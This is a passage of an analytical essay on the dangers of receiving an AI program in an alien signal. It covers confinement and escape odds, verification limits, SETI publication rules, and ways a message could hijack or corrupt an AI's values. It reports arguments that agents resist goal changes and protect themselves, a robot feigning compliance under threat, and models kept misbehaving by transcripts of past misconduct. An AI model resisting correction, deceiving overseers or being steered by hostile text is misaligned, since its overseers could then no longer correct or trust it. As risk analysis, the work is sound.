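| Halves every year | 3% | 31% | 52% | 52% |
| Is 0.001 divided by the number of the day | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Halves every day | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the third row, escape is in theory certain to happen "at some point", but the chance that it has happened would take about 10³⁰⁰ days to reach one half.

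The real risk could fall as guards learn from near misses and engineers close gaps, but it might well rise, because the AI would also be learning about its guards. The value of 0.001 is only an illustration, and against a superintelligence the first day's risk could be close to 1. Stopping early also does nothing about what has already left the box, so a blueprint that the group has copied out is just as dangerous after the bombs have gone off.

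The number of experiments matters as much as their length, because many parties could receive the same signal. If 100 groups each ran the program with a 1% chance of letting it out, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%. Hippke and Learned's conclusion is more convincing when many groups run the program, because a careful group can end its own experiment but not anyone else's.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

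If the receivers could prove that a program was harmless, they wouldn't need to confine it, but a 1953 result by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice seems to rule this out. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it concerns what the program computes rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. *Rice's Theorem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, concludes from this that no fully general procedure can check whether code is free of bugs.

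The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, shows the connection with a two-line program. The first line runs another program and the second does something unsafe, so the unsafe act happens only if the other program stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

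*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more intuitive version. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect checker. An opponent can write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code, then misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it. An alien sender would need a copy of our checker to use this trick, but the trick shows why no checker is right about every program.

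Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from Rice's theorem that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. CSER replied that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. *Design, implement and verify* gives the example of a program that adds two numbers correctly unless some unrelated machine halts, in which case its answer is off by one. Verifying that program could be impossible, but someone building a calculator would have no reason to write it that way. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further than CSER and disputes whether Rice's theorem applies in general to traits such as being contained or moral.

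Engineers prove properties of programs in daily use. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof-checking program of the same name, describes software at Amazon's cloud business that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out facts about individuals from them. More than 12,000 lines of formal proof establish that the noise has the right distribution.

However, Amazon's engineers built their program so that they could prove things about it, while a program from space would arrive already written. AI safety researchers usually respond to Rice's theorem by saying that we can design our AIs so that we can prove things about them, and don't have to deal with an arbitrary one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a machine we had to take as a black box "might as well have arrived from outer space",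 and put our chances of controlling a superintelligence from there at roughly zero. Russell was contrasting this with the task we actually face, but the receivers of an alien AI would face the task he described.

Even so, the receivers would have to check only one program, not all possible programs. They could also use a checker that is allowed to give up. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but not one that answers "safe" when it finds a proof and "don't know" otherwise. Such a checker never approves a program that lacks the property, though it fails to approve many that have it. Receivers who don't have to run anything can accept that limitation.

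The same distinction limits a more recent pessimistic argument. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs, and from Gödel's work on unprovable truths that an AI could be safe even if nobody could prove it. The first conclusion is right if it means that no verifier can do this for every program, but some programs are easy to certify over all inputs, such as one that ignores its input and prints "hello". The second implies that a cautious receiver would reject some harmless AIs, but it doesn't imply that the receiver would accept a harmful one.

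Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, one could examine every state a finite machine can reach, but this is little help in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest that 2⁸⁰ states might be manageable, but a machine with one megabit of memory has about 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

### A proof that travels with the program

The remaining difficulty is finding the proof. Receivers might study an alien program for centuries without understanding how it works, but the sender, who designed it, could supply a proof with it. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Factoring 8,051 into 83 × 97 takes some effort, but anybody can confirm the answer by multiplying.

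Computer scientists worked out this arrangement in the 1990s for ordinary untrusted software. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called it proof-carrying code. Their problem was how an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, could safely run code from a stranger. It works in four steps:

1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that code may read only certain parts of memory.
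2. The stranger writes a program and a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The kernel works out from the program itself which statement the proof has to establish. If anybody alters the program on the way, the proof must still fit the altered version.
4. The kernel checks each step of the proof and runs the program only if every step is valid.

The kernel doesn't need to trust the stranger or understand how they found the proof. Necula says it also needs no cryptography or outside authority. Lee (1996) reported tests on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. The filters with proofs ran faster than those protected by earlier methods because the kernel checked them once beforehand instead of monitoring them as they ran.

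A weak checker can therefore verify the work of a much stronger prover. AI has already made this common. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean code. A computer can check the proof even though hardly anyone will read all of it.

The checker has to be sound, though. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found a bug that made Lean display a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An alien sender could not study Lean to find such bugs, and receivers could reduce the danger further by writing several independent checkers and requiring all of them to agree.

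Distance creates a different problem for proof-carrying code. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the stranger who sends the code can read the receiver's safety policy before writing the proof. A sender a thousand light-years away doesn't know our policy, and sending it and waiting for an answer would take two thousand years. The sender could still define a computer in the message and prove something about how the program runs on it, such as that it never uses more than a certain amount of memory. But receivers who simulated that computer could impose this limit themselves, so the proof would add little to a well-built simulator.

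### A probe that meets a superior AI

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, are much more pessimistic about checking. They imagine a probe whose AI acts as humanity's ambassador and meets an alien AI that is probably older and far more capable. Even if the probe can read all of the alien AI's code, as it could if the alien AI arrived as a signal, they claim that a program able to prove that code safe "would need to be at least as powerful as the program it checks", and they cite Löb's theorem as the proof.

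The theorem concerns a simple program that Hein and Baxter call ProofSeeker. Given a statement *X*, it goes through all possible proofs one at a time and stops only if it finds a valid proof of *X*. Let *L*(*X*) be the statement "if ProofSeeker stops on *X*, then *X* is true". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system can prove *L*(*X*) only if it can already prove *X*, even though *L*(*X*) looks obviously correct, since a proof of *X* ought to make *X* true. The system therefore cannot show in advance that its own proofs of *X* can be trusted.

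Hein and Baxter let *X* be the statement "the alien program is safe" and let ProofSeeker be the probe's AI. They argue that the probe cannot prove *L*(*X*) because it is deductively inferior to the alien, and therefore cannot show that the program is safe.

This does not follow. Löb's theorem implies that the probe cannot prove *L*(*X*) only if we already know that it cannot prove *X*, which is what Hein and Baxter set out to show. They derive this from the disputed assumption that the probe is inferior. The probe also doesn't need to prove *L*(*X*), which is the claim that its proofs of *X* would be reliable. To establish that the alien program is safe, it needs a proof of *X*. The theorem also applies to any statement *X*, including "2 + 2 = 4", and doesn't compare the intelligence of two programs.

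Simple examples also count against the claim that a checker must be as capable as what it checks. If a superintelligent program runs inside a loop that counts its steps and shuts it down after a million, a very simple checker can prove that the whole thing will stop, without understanding anything inside the loop. Conversely, a short, simple program could search for a contradiction in the axioms the probe reasons from, and fire a laser at the probe if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program will never fire the laser. But Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the probe cannot prove that the program is harmless.

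Part of Hein and Baxter's claim still stands after the second example. An alien proof might depend on axioms that the probe has no reason to accept, so the probe could check every step and still be unsure of the conclusion. It would lack strong enough axioms, rather than intelligence or speed.

Löb's theorem matters for trust between reasoners. *New report* (2015), which introduced a primer on the theorem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the world. An AI that plans to improve itself would like to know that whatever its successor proves will be true. It cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same logic, and if it adopts a stronger logic to do so, the difficulty returns for that logic. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* credits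 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with formalising this difficulty in 2013 as the "Löbian obstacle".

The probe would face the same obstacle if the alien AI announced that it had proved its own program safe. To accept the announcement on logical grounds, the probe would need to know that the alien's proofs are reliable in general. If the alien's logic includes the probe's own, the probe cannot prove this reliability, but it can avoid the problem by asking to see the proof.

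Hein and Baxter make a stronger argument when they say that the probe cannot predict everything a superior AI will do. Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays far better than they do, since anyone who could would play equally well. But if the program checks each move against the rules before playing it, we can easily prove that it will make only legal moves. Proving a property of all possible actions doesn't require knowing which action comes next.

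### What the proof leaves out

Necula and Lee write that proof-carrying code lets a computer determine "with certainty" that a stranger's program is safe to run, while Hippke and Learned say that nobody can decontaminate a message with certainty. Both can be right because they mean different things by "safe". Necula and Lee mean that the program obeys the published policy, and Hippke and Learned mean that no catastrophe follows.

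Even for ordinary software, the policy may omit something important. In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had proved correct, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Receivers would need a program like this to unpack a compressed message. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that 105 million test runs produced two bugs, both outside the verified code. One was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which every such proof assumes is correct. The other let an attacker make the program unusable, which the proofs didn't rule out because the specification didn't cover it.

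The missing requirement was easy to state once somebody noticed it, but the requirements for an alien AI would be harder to state. Receivers could specify that the AI must stop after a certain time, stay within its memory and send nothing over a network. An AI that met all these requirements could still make a persuasive offer to a guard, or provide a blueprint for a cure that kills its users a year later.

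Melo and colleagues propose a filter in which a judging program examines each of an AI's outputs and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. If the AI and the judge both always stop, the combination is guaranteed to produce only outputs that the judge accepts. The proof is simple and works for an AI of any intelligence. But they acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For the cure, the judge would have to predict what a new molecule does inside a human body and what people will do once they know how to make it.

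A judge is feasible where a machine can check the answer completely. Receivers could ask the alien program for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and have a sealed computer check it and report only "valid" or "not valid". If it reported "valid", they would learn that the hypothesis is true. To learn why, they would have to read a text written by the sender, and nobody knows how to state precisely what would make that text safe to read.

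## Whether an alien message should be published, run or destroyed

Receivers who can't show that a message is safe still have to decide what to do with it. The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an independent body, provides the closest thing to agreed rules. It adopted its first guidance for SETI researchers in 1989 and the latest version in June 2026. No researcher, government or company has to follow it.

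### What the 2026 declaration says about content

The IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) lets discoverers keep quiet while they check a candidate signal. Once the investigators agree that the signal is extraterrestrial, they should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the Secretary General of the United Nations. Their report should go through peer review and include the underlying data, the analysis and "any detected information content". They should also share all the data and code with scientists abroad, and keep copies in at least two repositories in different places.

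Two clauses of the declaration might leave room for caution. One calls for "precautionary protocols" to protect the evidence, but it mentions them alongside tamper-proof records, so it seems to be about protecting the data from people. The other calls on researchers to work with legal authorities on managing the release of information about detections, which could one day cover dangerous content. The declaration says that nobody should reply before international consultations, but it has no rule against running a program found in a message or building a machine it describes.

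The drafters may not have considered the problem. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) lists the main changes from the previous version, and none concerns hazardous content. The IAA's press release announcing the update, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), says the process involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. The drafters invited that many people to comment on the August 2025 draft, but only 30 answered the main questionnaire, which is too few to show that the field has thought about the risk of publishing hostile software and accepted it.

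### Garrett's defence of openness

Garrett chairs the IAA's SETI committee and led the group that drafted the declaration. In *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, a Space.com article about the new declaration, he promised that every dataset and every line of analysis code would become public once astronomers had confirmed a discovery. His paper on information-rich signals, written after the IAA adopted the declaration, considers where that promise might cause problems. It raises questions for future guidance but proposes no changes to the declaration.

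Publishing a beacon is easy, because it contains nothing that anyone could exploit. An information-rich signal might contain usable knowledge of engineering or biology, so Garrett expects much of the work to shift from verifying the signal to looking after its contents. States and companies would race to use that knowledge first. Even for A Sign in Space, which only simulated an alien message, the organisers had to take steps against commercial interest.

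Garrett thinks such a race would reward speed over care and tempt competitors to hide the methods others need to check their results. AI makes this worse because a system trained only on human languages and images might turn an alien message into a fluent, coherent text that reflects its training more than the signal. Scientists could test any claims the text made about nature, but the tests might take years, and a government might act on the translation before then.

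Publication is also irreversible once people have copied the file widely, and the decision to publish may come before anyone understands the contents or their dangers. Garrett nevertheless holds that openness should remain the default and that secrecy carries the greater risks. Open data lets other scientists catch faulty instruments, local interference and wishful interpretation. A candidate signal called blc1 reached the press while astronomers were still analysing it, and it turned out to be radio interference. Garrett accepts that openness binds only those who choose it, but thinks people could check private claims against a trusted public record.

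These are good reasons to publish the evidence that a signal is real, but they don't show that its contents are safe to publish. Garrett asks whether researchers could make the two decisions separately. This would be difficult because other observatories need the position and frequency to confirm the signal, and anyone who has those can record the message too. He expects that the raw data, or the means of obtaining them, will usually be widely available before anybody understands the content. In effect, the discoverers will have published any message before they know whether there is one. Researchers could make the decisions separately if the message were much fainter than the beacon, because many observatories could then confirm the beacon but only a few could record the message.

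### Turchin's rules of secrecy and delay

Turchin thought the previous protocol gave little protection against a SETI attack, so he proposed adding much stricter rules to it. These rules conflict with the 2026 declaration on nearly every point.

| Subject | IAA declaration (2026) | Turchin's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the source | Several observatories should confirm the signal, so they need to know it | Only the finders and a small group of trustees know it |
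| Content | Discoverers include it in their public report | Nobody publishes it in full or stores it on a computer with an internet connection |
| Frequency | Researchers seek an international agreement to protect it | A satellite jams it if the message is dangerous |
| Programs and machines in the message | No rule | Nobody runs or builds them |
| Further listening | Astronomers keep monitoring the source | Deliberate searches wait for humanity's own superintelligent AI, or move to a single centre |

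Turchin wants to keep the source secret because a private dish 1 to 3 metres across might be enough to download the message if the signal were strong. But the attack he describes begins with a beacon, a blinking star that astronomers can see from thousands of light-years away, so no group of trustees could hide it. Secrecy is more practical for a faint signal that one observatory has found by chance.

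Jamming would probably come too late. At Turchin's rate of 100 bits a second, a 1-gigabit message would take 116 days to arrive, and confirming that it was artificial could easily take longer. By then, several observatories might have complete recordings. Turchin would also ban people from owning equipment that can receive the signal, but if a small dish is enough, inspectors would have to look for ordinary hardware in every country.

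Destroying the message, which Hippke and Learned present as the only alternative to accepting the risk, has a similar weakness. Deleting every recording achieves little if the transmitter keeps repeating the message and people know where to point a dish. If the source is secret, keeping a single copy on a disconnected computer is nearly as safe as keeping none. That copy could still leak, but it would let researchers later study a message that might be valuable.

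The rule against running programs is the easiest to adopt, since the IAA could add it without changing its policy on openness. But the rule only works if everybody obeys it. If 30,000 people had the program and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of running it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would run it.

Turchin considers delay the best protection. He expects humanity to create a powerful AI this century, and thinks it could screen messages as antivirus software screens files. The physicist Alexander Panov told him that a delay would not work, and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin agrees that a delay is unlikely, because SETI has many enthusiastic and independent groups. A commenter in the online discussion *X-risks of SETI and METI?* tentatively gave a more general reason for waiting, which is that once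 we know aliens exist, we cannot go back to not knowing.

Turchin also admits that our AI might fall victim to an alien AI that had developed for millions of years longer. This weakens his proposal considerably, because an AI that screens messages has to process them, and a few decades of progress would hardly close a gap of millions of years. An AI that refused to run unknown programs would be safer, but humans could follow that rule now without an AI. Delay might still help, because people who already had a powerful AI would have less reason to run an alien one.

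### The dispute over guarding the telescopes

Wisian and Traphagan (2020), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argue that merely detecting a signal could cause a conflict between states, whatever the message contains. Wisian (2020) summarises the reasoning in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*. Communicating over interstellar distances takes a large observatory with specialised staff, and he supposes that the world has about a dozen. The American-led coalition decided to destroy far more sites than that in Iraq. A superpower that expected revolutionary technology from the aliens might therefore think it could keep its own access and cut off everybody else's. Wisian, a retired major general in the US Air Force, warns that this could start a world war over information.

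Their paper recommends guarding SETI sites and staff with security measures like those at nuclear plants and biological weapons laboratories. In his summary, Wisian instead calls for binding treaties and jointly run observatories whose data no member country could cut off, so he does not simply favor secrecy.

Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that a monopoly would be almost impossible. Big radio telescopes are expensive because they can search many frequencies across most of the sky. Once astronomers have found a signal, they can receive it with a much simpler instrument that has a single narrowband receiver and a motor to follow one point in the sky. Engineers could adapt satellite dishes and combine them if the signal was weak. Wright and colleagues put the cost somewhere between tens of thousands and millions of dollars,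 which a huge number of organisations could afford. The need for a dialogue would also undermine a monopoly, because an answer from even the nearest star would take at least eight years, giving rivals time to build their own equipment.

Wright and colleagues also think that guarding the telescopes could provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent. If observatories suddenly put up fences and stopped sharing data, other countries might conclude that the observatories had found something. The secret would probably not last anyway, since even closely guarded nuclear weapon designs leaked to spies within a few years. Wright and colleagues recommend that observatories publish raw data as soon as they can, so that other researchers would notice if anyone began withholding it. They would still protect the scientists, who might face harassment.

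Wright and colleagues have the better argument about the risk of war. Both sides fear that a state might wrongly believe a monopoly was possible, and secrecy would encourage that belief. But their main point is much less comforting if the message itself is dangerous. If anybody with a modest dish can receive the signal, no country can monopolise it or keep it from a reckless group. Publishing the data would show what had arrived but wouldn't reveal who had run it.

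Two other arguments from Wright and colleagues don't cover an AI sent as a program. They compare an advanced alien message to a textbook on nuclear weapons given to medieval scholars, who could neither understand it nor build anything from it. But people can run a program without understanding it. A program that arrives complete also doesn't require a conversation, so the eight-year wait gives no protection. Wright and colleagues allow that advanced AI might be an exception, because humanity is already close enough to developing it to use what the aliens sent. They expect countries to share such technology by treaty, as the members of the ITER fusion project do.

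### The case for running the message

Despite his warnings, Turchin describes one situation in which humanity should run an alien AI. If 99% of civilisations at our stage die out, and the AI is equally likely to kill us or save us, running it would raise our chance of survival from 1% to 50%. Turchin thinks such a message might come from altruists who know that young civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

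Let *p* be our chance of survival without the message and *q* our chance if we run it. If survival is all that matters, we should run it whenever *q* is greater than *p*. The table shows how many percentage points we would gain or lose by running it.

| Survival without the message (*p*) | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | +9 | +49 | +89 |
| 10% | −9 | 0 | +40 | +80 |
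| 50% | −49 | −40 | 0 | +40 |
| 90% | −89 | −80 | −40 | 0 |

If our chance of surviving without the program is only 1%, we should run it even if it has a 90% chance of killing us. If our chance is 90%, Turchin's 50% gamble would lower it by 40 percentage points. His example therefore depends on extreme pessimism about *p*, which he assumes for illustration.

His value of 50% for *q* is hard to reconcile with the rest of his article. By his selection argument, one infected civilisation among ten million healthy ones would send half of all signals, which happens to match that value. With a hundred infected civilisations, only 1 signal in 101 would come from a healthy sender. Even if every healthy sender offered an AI that could save us, *q* would be about 1%, and running the message would gain us nothing. Many healthy senders would presumably send a greeting or a picture instead, so the friendly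 share of messages that contain an AI would be even smaller.

The comparison also leaves out the option of studying the message first. If the 99% risk of extinction were spread evenly over a century, we would have a 63% chance of surviving the next ten years. Ten years of study would then be worthwhile only if it raised *q* from 50% to at least 79%, because 63% of 79% is about 50%. If our chance of surviving the century were 50%, we would have a 93% chance of surviving the ten years, and study would need to raise *q* only to about 54%. The case for running the message immediately is therefore much weaker unless disaster is close.

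A hostile sender would want us to reason as Turchin does, and could try to lower our estimate of *p* by warning of an approaching enemy and raise our estimate of *q* by promising protection. The promise should not reassure us if hostile senders would make it as readily as friendly ones, and it should make us more suspicious if they would make it more readily. Suppose we initially think the sender is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. If a quarter of friendly senders and all hostile senders would promise protection, then receiving the promise should reduce our estimate of the chance that the sender is friendly to 20%.

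The sender might not even need to warn us. Turchin argues that a hostile message would itself be evidence that civilisations like ours seldom last. The more we suspect the message is hostile, the worse our prospects look, and on Turchin's reasoning this makes the gamble of running it more attractive.

Different receivers would also assign different values to *p*. A government about to lose a war might put its own chance of survival at 1% while most people put humanity's at 90%. If that government has the message and a computer, it can run the program without anyone else's consent.

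## How reading a message could change what an AI values

An AI can read a hostile message without running any program in it. How reading it could change the AI's values depends on where those values come from. Programmers might give an agent a fixed goal, or build one that infers from evidence what it should value. An agent might also revise its values in response to a good moral argument, and a language model's character depends partly on the text it is reading. Real systems may combine these designs.

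### An agent with a fixed goal

A utility function is a rule that scores how good each outcome is. A chess robot's might count the games it wins against good players. The AI researcher Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, predicts that such a robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. From even an excellent essay in praise of checkers, the robot would learn only that somebody likes checkers. The essay wouldn't change its values, because the robot doesn't value chess on the basis of an argument that a better argument could defeat.

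A message can still change the robot's beliefs. If it convinces the robot that a chess school in Oslo sells excellent lessons, the robot may send its money to a thief. A message could also exploit a software flaw, such as the buffer overflow that Leech considered, and overwrite the stored utility function. That would be a real and lasting change of values, but the message would cause it by acting as a program, regardless of what it meant.

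False beliefs can even lead an agent to change its own goal. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. Suppose the chess robot expects to win a million games, and the sender of a message threatens to destroy it unless it rewrites its utility function so that it plays half as much chess. If the robot believes the threat is real with probability *p*, it expects to win (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 games if it refuses and 500,000 if it complies. It should therefore comply if *p* is above 50%, even if the threat is a bluff. Pretending to comply would be better still, so the threat works best if the sender can inspect the robot, which a sender light-years away cannot do.

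An agent also has to keep applying its fixed goal as its understanding of the world improves. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that an agent might have to translate its goal when its ontology, its basic account of what exists, changes. Consider a conservation AI with the goal of keeping a healthy population of every species. Biologists long counted one species of giraffe, and many now count four. If the AI accepts the newer count, it will protect four populations instead of one, even though nobody has changed its goal. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes the same problem for an AI whose concept of lying no longer fits the world once it thinks in terms of a new physics. An alien science textbook might redraw more important categories, such as "person" or "alive", and a hostile author would redraw them to suit its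 own aims.

### A value learner that trusts its mail

A message can change a value learner's working aim without any threat or malfunction, because the learner is supposed to change its aim when the evidence changes. Suppose a learner thinks its makers want either A or B, and gives B a probability of 1%. It then reads a message that is 10,000 times likelier to arrive if they want B. Bayes' rule says how far it should change its mind:

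*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/99 × 10,000 ≈ 101*

Odds of 101 to 1 are a probability of about 99%. One text has reversed what the AI works for.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the message depends only on what the makers want. Suppose the learner also allows a 1% chance that the source is a forger who would send the message whatever the makers want. Assume that an honest source always sends it if the makers want B, and sends it one time in 10,000 if they want A. In a million situations, the makers want B in 10,000, and the message arrives in all of them. They want A in the other 990,000. Forgers send the message in 9,900 of these, and honest sources send it in about 98 of the rest.

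The message therefore arrives in 19,998 situations, and the makers want B in 10,000 of them, or about 50%. The learner should also raise its estimate of the chance that the message is forged from 1% to 50%.

| How much likelier the message is under B, if honest | No forgery considered | 0.1% chance of forgery | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 50% | 48% | 34% | 8% |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 90% | 50% | 9% |
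| 1,000,000 times | 99.99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

With a 1% chance of forgery, making the message a hundred times more convincing barely changes the odds. In general, if the chance of forgery is *f*, the message can multiply the odds by at most 1/*f*. A sender facing such a learner gains little by making a strong case for B and much more by looking authentic. The learner needs a model of who could have written the message and what each possible author would have said.

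The model has to cover more than one message at a time. Suppose ten messages arrive, each certain to be sent if the makers want B and half as likely if they want A. A learner that treated the messages as independent would raise its probability that the makers want B from 1% to 91%. If there is a 1% chance that one forger wrote all ten and would have done so whatever the makers want, the learner should raise it only to 48%.

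Suspicion also has a drawback, because a learner as suspicious as the one in the last column of the table would barely respond if its makers really did change their minds and told it so. A better solution is a channel that is hard to forge, such as a conversation in person, so that the learner can trust some messages a great deal and others hardly at all. The sender would then want to attack the learner's trust in that channel. If a message convinced the learner that impostors had replaced its makers and would deny it, the learner would disregard the real makers' denials.

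A convincing forgery also removes the learner's reason to check. Suppose the learner would lose 100 units of value by pursuing the wrong aim and 2 by asking its makers. If it is 50% confident that its aim is right, going ahead without asking has an expected loss of 50, so it should ask. At 99% confidence the expected loss is only 1, so it shouldn't ask. Carlsmith raises a related doubt about using an AI's uncertainty to control it. The AI may stop accepting correction once its uncertainty is resolved, and until then it has a reason to resolve it in unwelcome ways, such as scanning its user's brain.

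### When persuasion is corruption

Developers who doubted their own moral views might build an AI that changes its values when it is given a good enough argument. Philosophers have long disputed whether a moral belief can motivate an agent by itself. Bostrom cites David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, a moral argument can influence only an agent that already wants something relevant, such as to act rightly. Such an agent is like a value learner, except that it wants to know what is good and can't settle the question by asking its makers.

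Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could want almost anything. If so, a brilliant argument about ethics is evidence that its author is clever, but hardly any evidence that the author is good. An AI therefore has a reason not to defer to a superintelligent sender on moral questions the way a layman defers to a physicist, though it might be tempted to.

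The definition of value corruption used so far covers any lasting change that the agent or its makers would have rejected beforehand. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone who decides to have a child may not like children, but can predict that they will come to value this child for its own sake. They accept this large change in advance, so the definition sensibly doesn't count it as corruption. It does worse with a slave owner in 1800 who reads an abolitionist pamphlet and frees his slaves. He would have rejected the change the day before, so the definition counts it as corruption, though most people would say that he learned something.

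One could ask whether a person would have accepted the process that changed his values, rather than the values he ended up with. He might have agreed beforehand to change his mind if someone showed him a sound argument, without expecting this conclusion. But if an AI accepts this procedure, a hostile sender knows to write an argument that looks sound to it.

Another proposal is to ask what the agent would value after long reflection with full information. The agent's later approval of a new value can't serve as a test, because successful corruption produces approval too. Reflection is a better test if it includes everything that could be said against the new value. But Carlsmith warns against assuming that an agent's "values-on-reflection" exist and are definite. They might depend on the order in which the agent considers the arguments, in which case a sender could steer the outcome just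 by having its message read first.

Another way to judge a change in values is by how it happened. Persuasion would be legitimate if it worked through reasons the agent can examine, and corrupt if it bypassed them, as flattery, exhaustion and hypnotic repetition do. This criterion would rule out many crude attacks, but not a sender who uses only arguments and picks them for their effect. Suppose one in a thousand false arguments would convince a certain agent. A writer who offers it one false argument has a 0.1% chance of convincing it, but a sender who can test 5,000 on a copy of the agent has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then send only that one.

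The obvious remaining criterion is truth. On this view, the slave owner learned because slavery really is wrong. Many people would accept that, but an agent can apply the test only if it can already recognise moral truth reliably, in which case it wouldn't need the argument.

None of these criteria is enough alone, but the example of the 5,000 arguments suggests a practical check. Before accepting a new value, the agent could ask whether the same sender could have produced an equally convincing case for the opposite. It could also ask other systems to argue the other side, look for people who reached the same conclusion independently, and wait for its makers to review the change. These steps would also have delayed the slave owner's change of mind, and his slaves would have suffered longer as a result.

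### A language model's borrowed character

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. At this stage, it continues a text in the voice of whoever seems to be writing it, such as a preacher if the text is a sermon. Developers then train it to behave like one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But the text in its context (everything the model can currently read, including the user's request) still affects which character it behaves like.

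The philosopher Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that this further training only reinforces shallow habits. In his account, the most effective hostile texts set the model's norms against each other, so that being helpful, for instance, seems to require doing harm. A person can notice such a conflict and think about which norm matters more in that case, but Millière holds that language models have no mechanism for doing so. He adds that newer models trained to reason step by step had not solved the problem when he wrote. He defines alignment by behaviour to avoid the question of whether a language model has values at all.

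A message can therefore bring out a character that the developers tried to suppress, but it does not change the model's weights. One can think of the weights as a rule that determines which character appears in which context. The message only supplies an unusual context, so this is hijacking, and it should end when the text is removed.

A hijacking may persist if the model works as an agent that keeps notes. An agent that writes the gist of a message into notes it reads every morning will encounter the message again each day. Menon and colleagues found that a transcript of earlier misconduct could keep some models misbehaving without any retraining. For someone who depends on the agent, a hijacking renewed daily is much like corruption, except that deleting the right file can cure it. Deleting the file may not be enough if developers have already used the agent's output as training data.

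### Why an agent would defend its goals

The main argument that an AI would resist such a change is that an agent with a goal has a reason to keep it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines "drives" as tendencies that advanced AI systems will show unless explicitly counteracted, and predicts that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro describes an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then spend its future working against everything it used to want, so an agent that can foresee this will take care to prevent it.

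Bostrom called an agent's tendency to protect its final goals from change "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them now. The argument applies only to final goals. An agent that wants to cure malaria should still drop a vaccine once it learns that the vaccine is useless. Bostrom discussed the idea again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, the book lists it with self-preservation among the sub-goals that nearly any agent would find useful.

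More capable agents should be better at protecting themselves. Omohundro points out that market competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. An AI that can examine and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. He also expects rational systems to develop ways to detect deception and resist manipulation, for the same reason they would guard against theft.

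Bostrom lists exceptional cases in which an agent may change its own goals, and a hostile sender might exploit some of them. An agent may change its goals to win trust, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake and letting others verify the change. A sender could offer an alliance on the condition that the agent make such a change. An agent may also change its goals because other agents have preferences about them and reward it for satisfying those preferences. And it may delete part of its utility function to save storage if it is convinced that the part will never matter.

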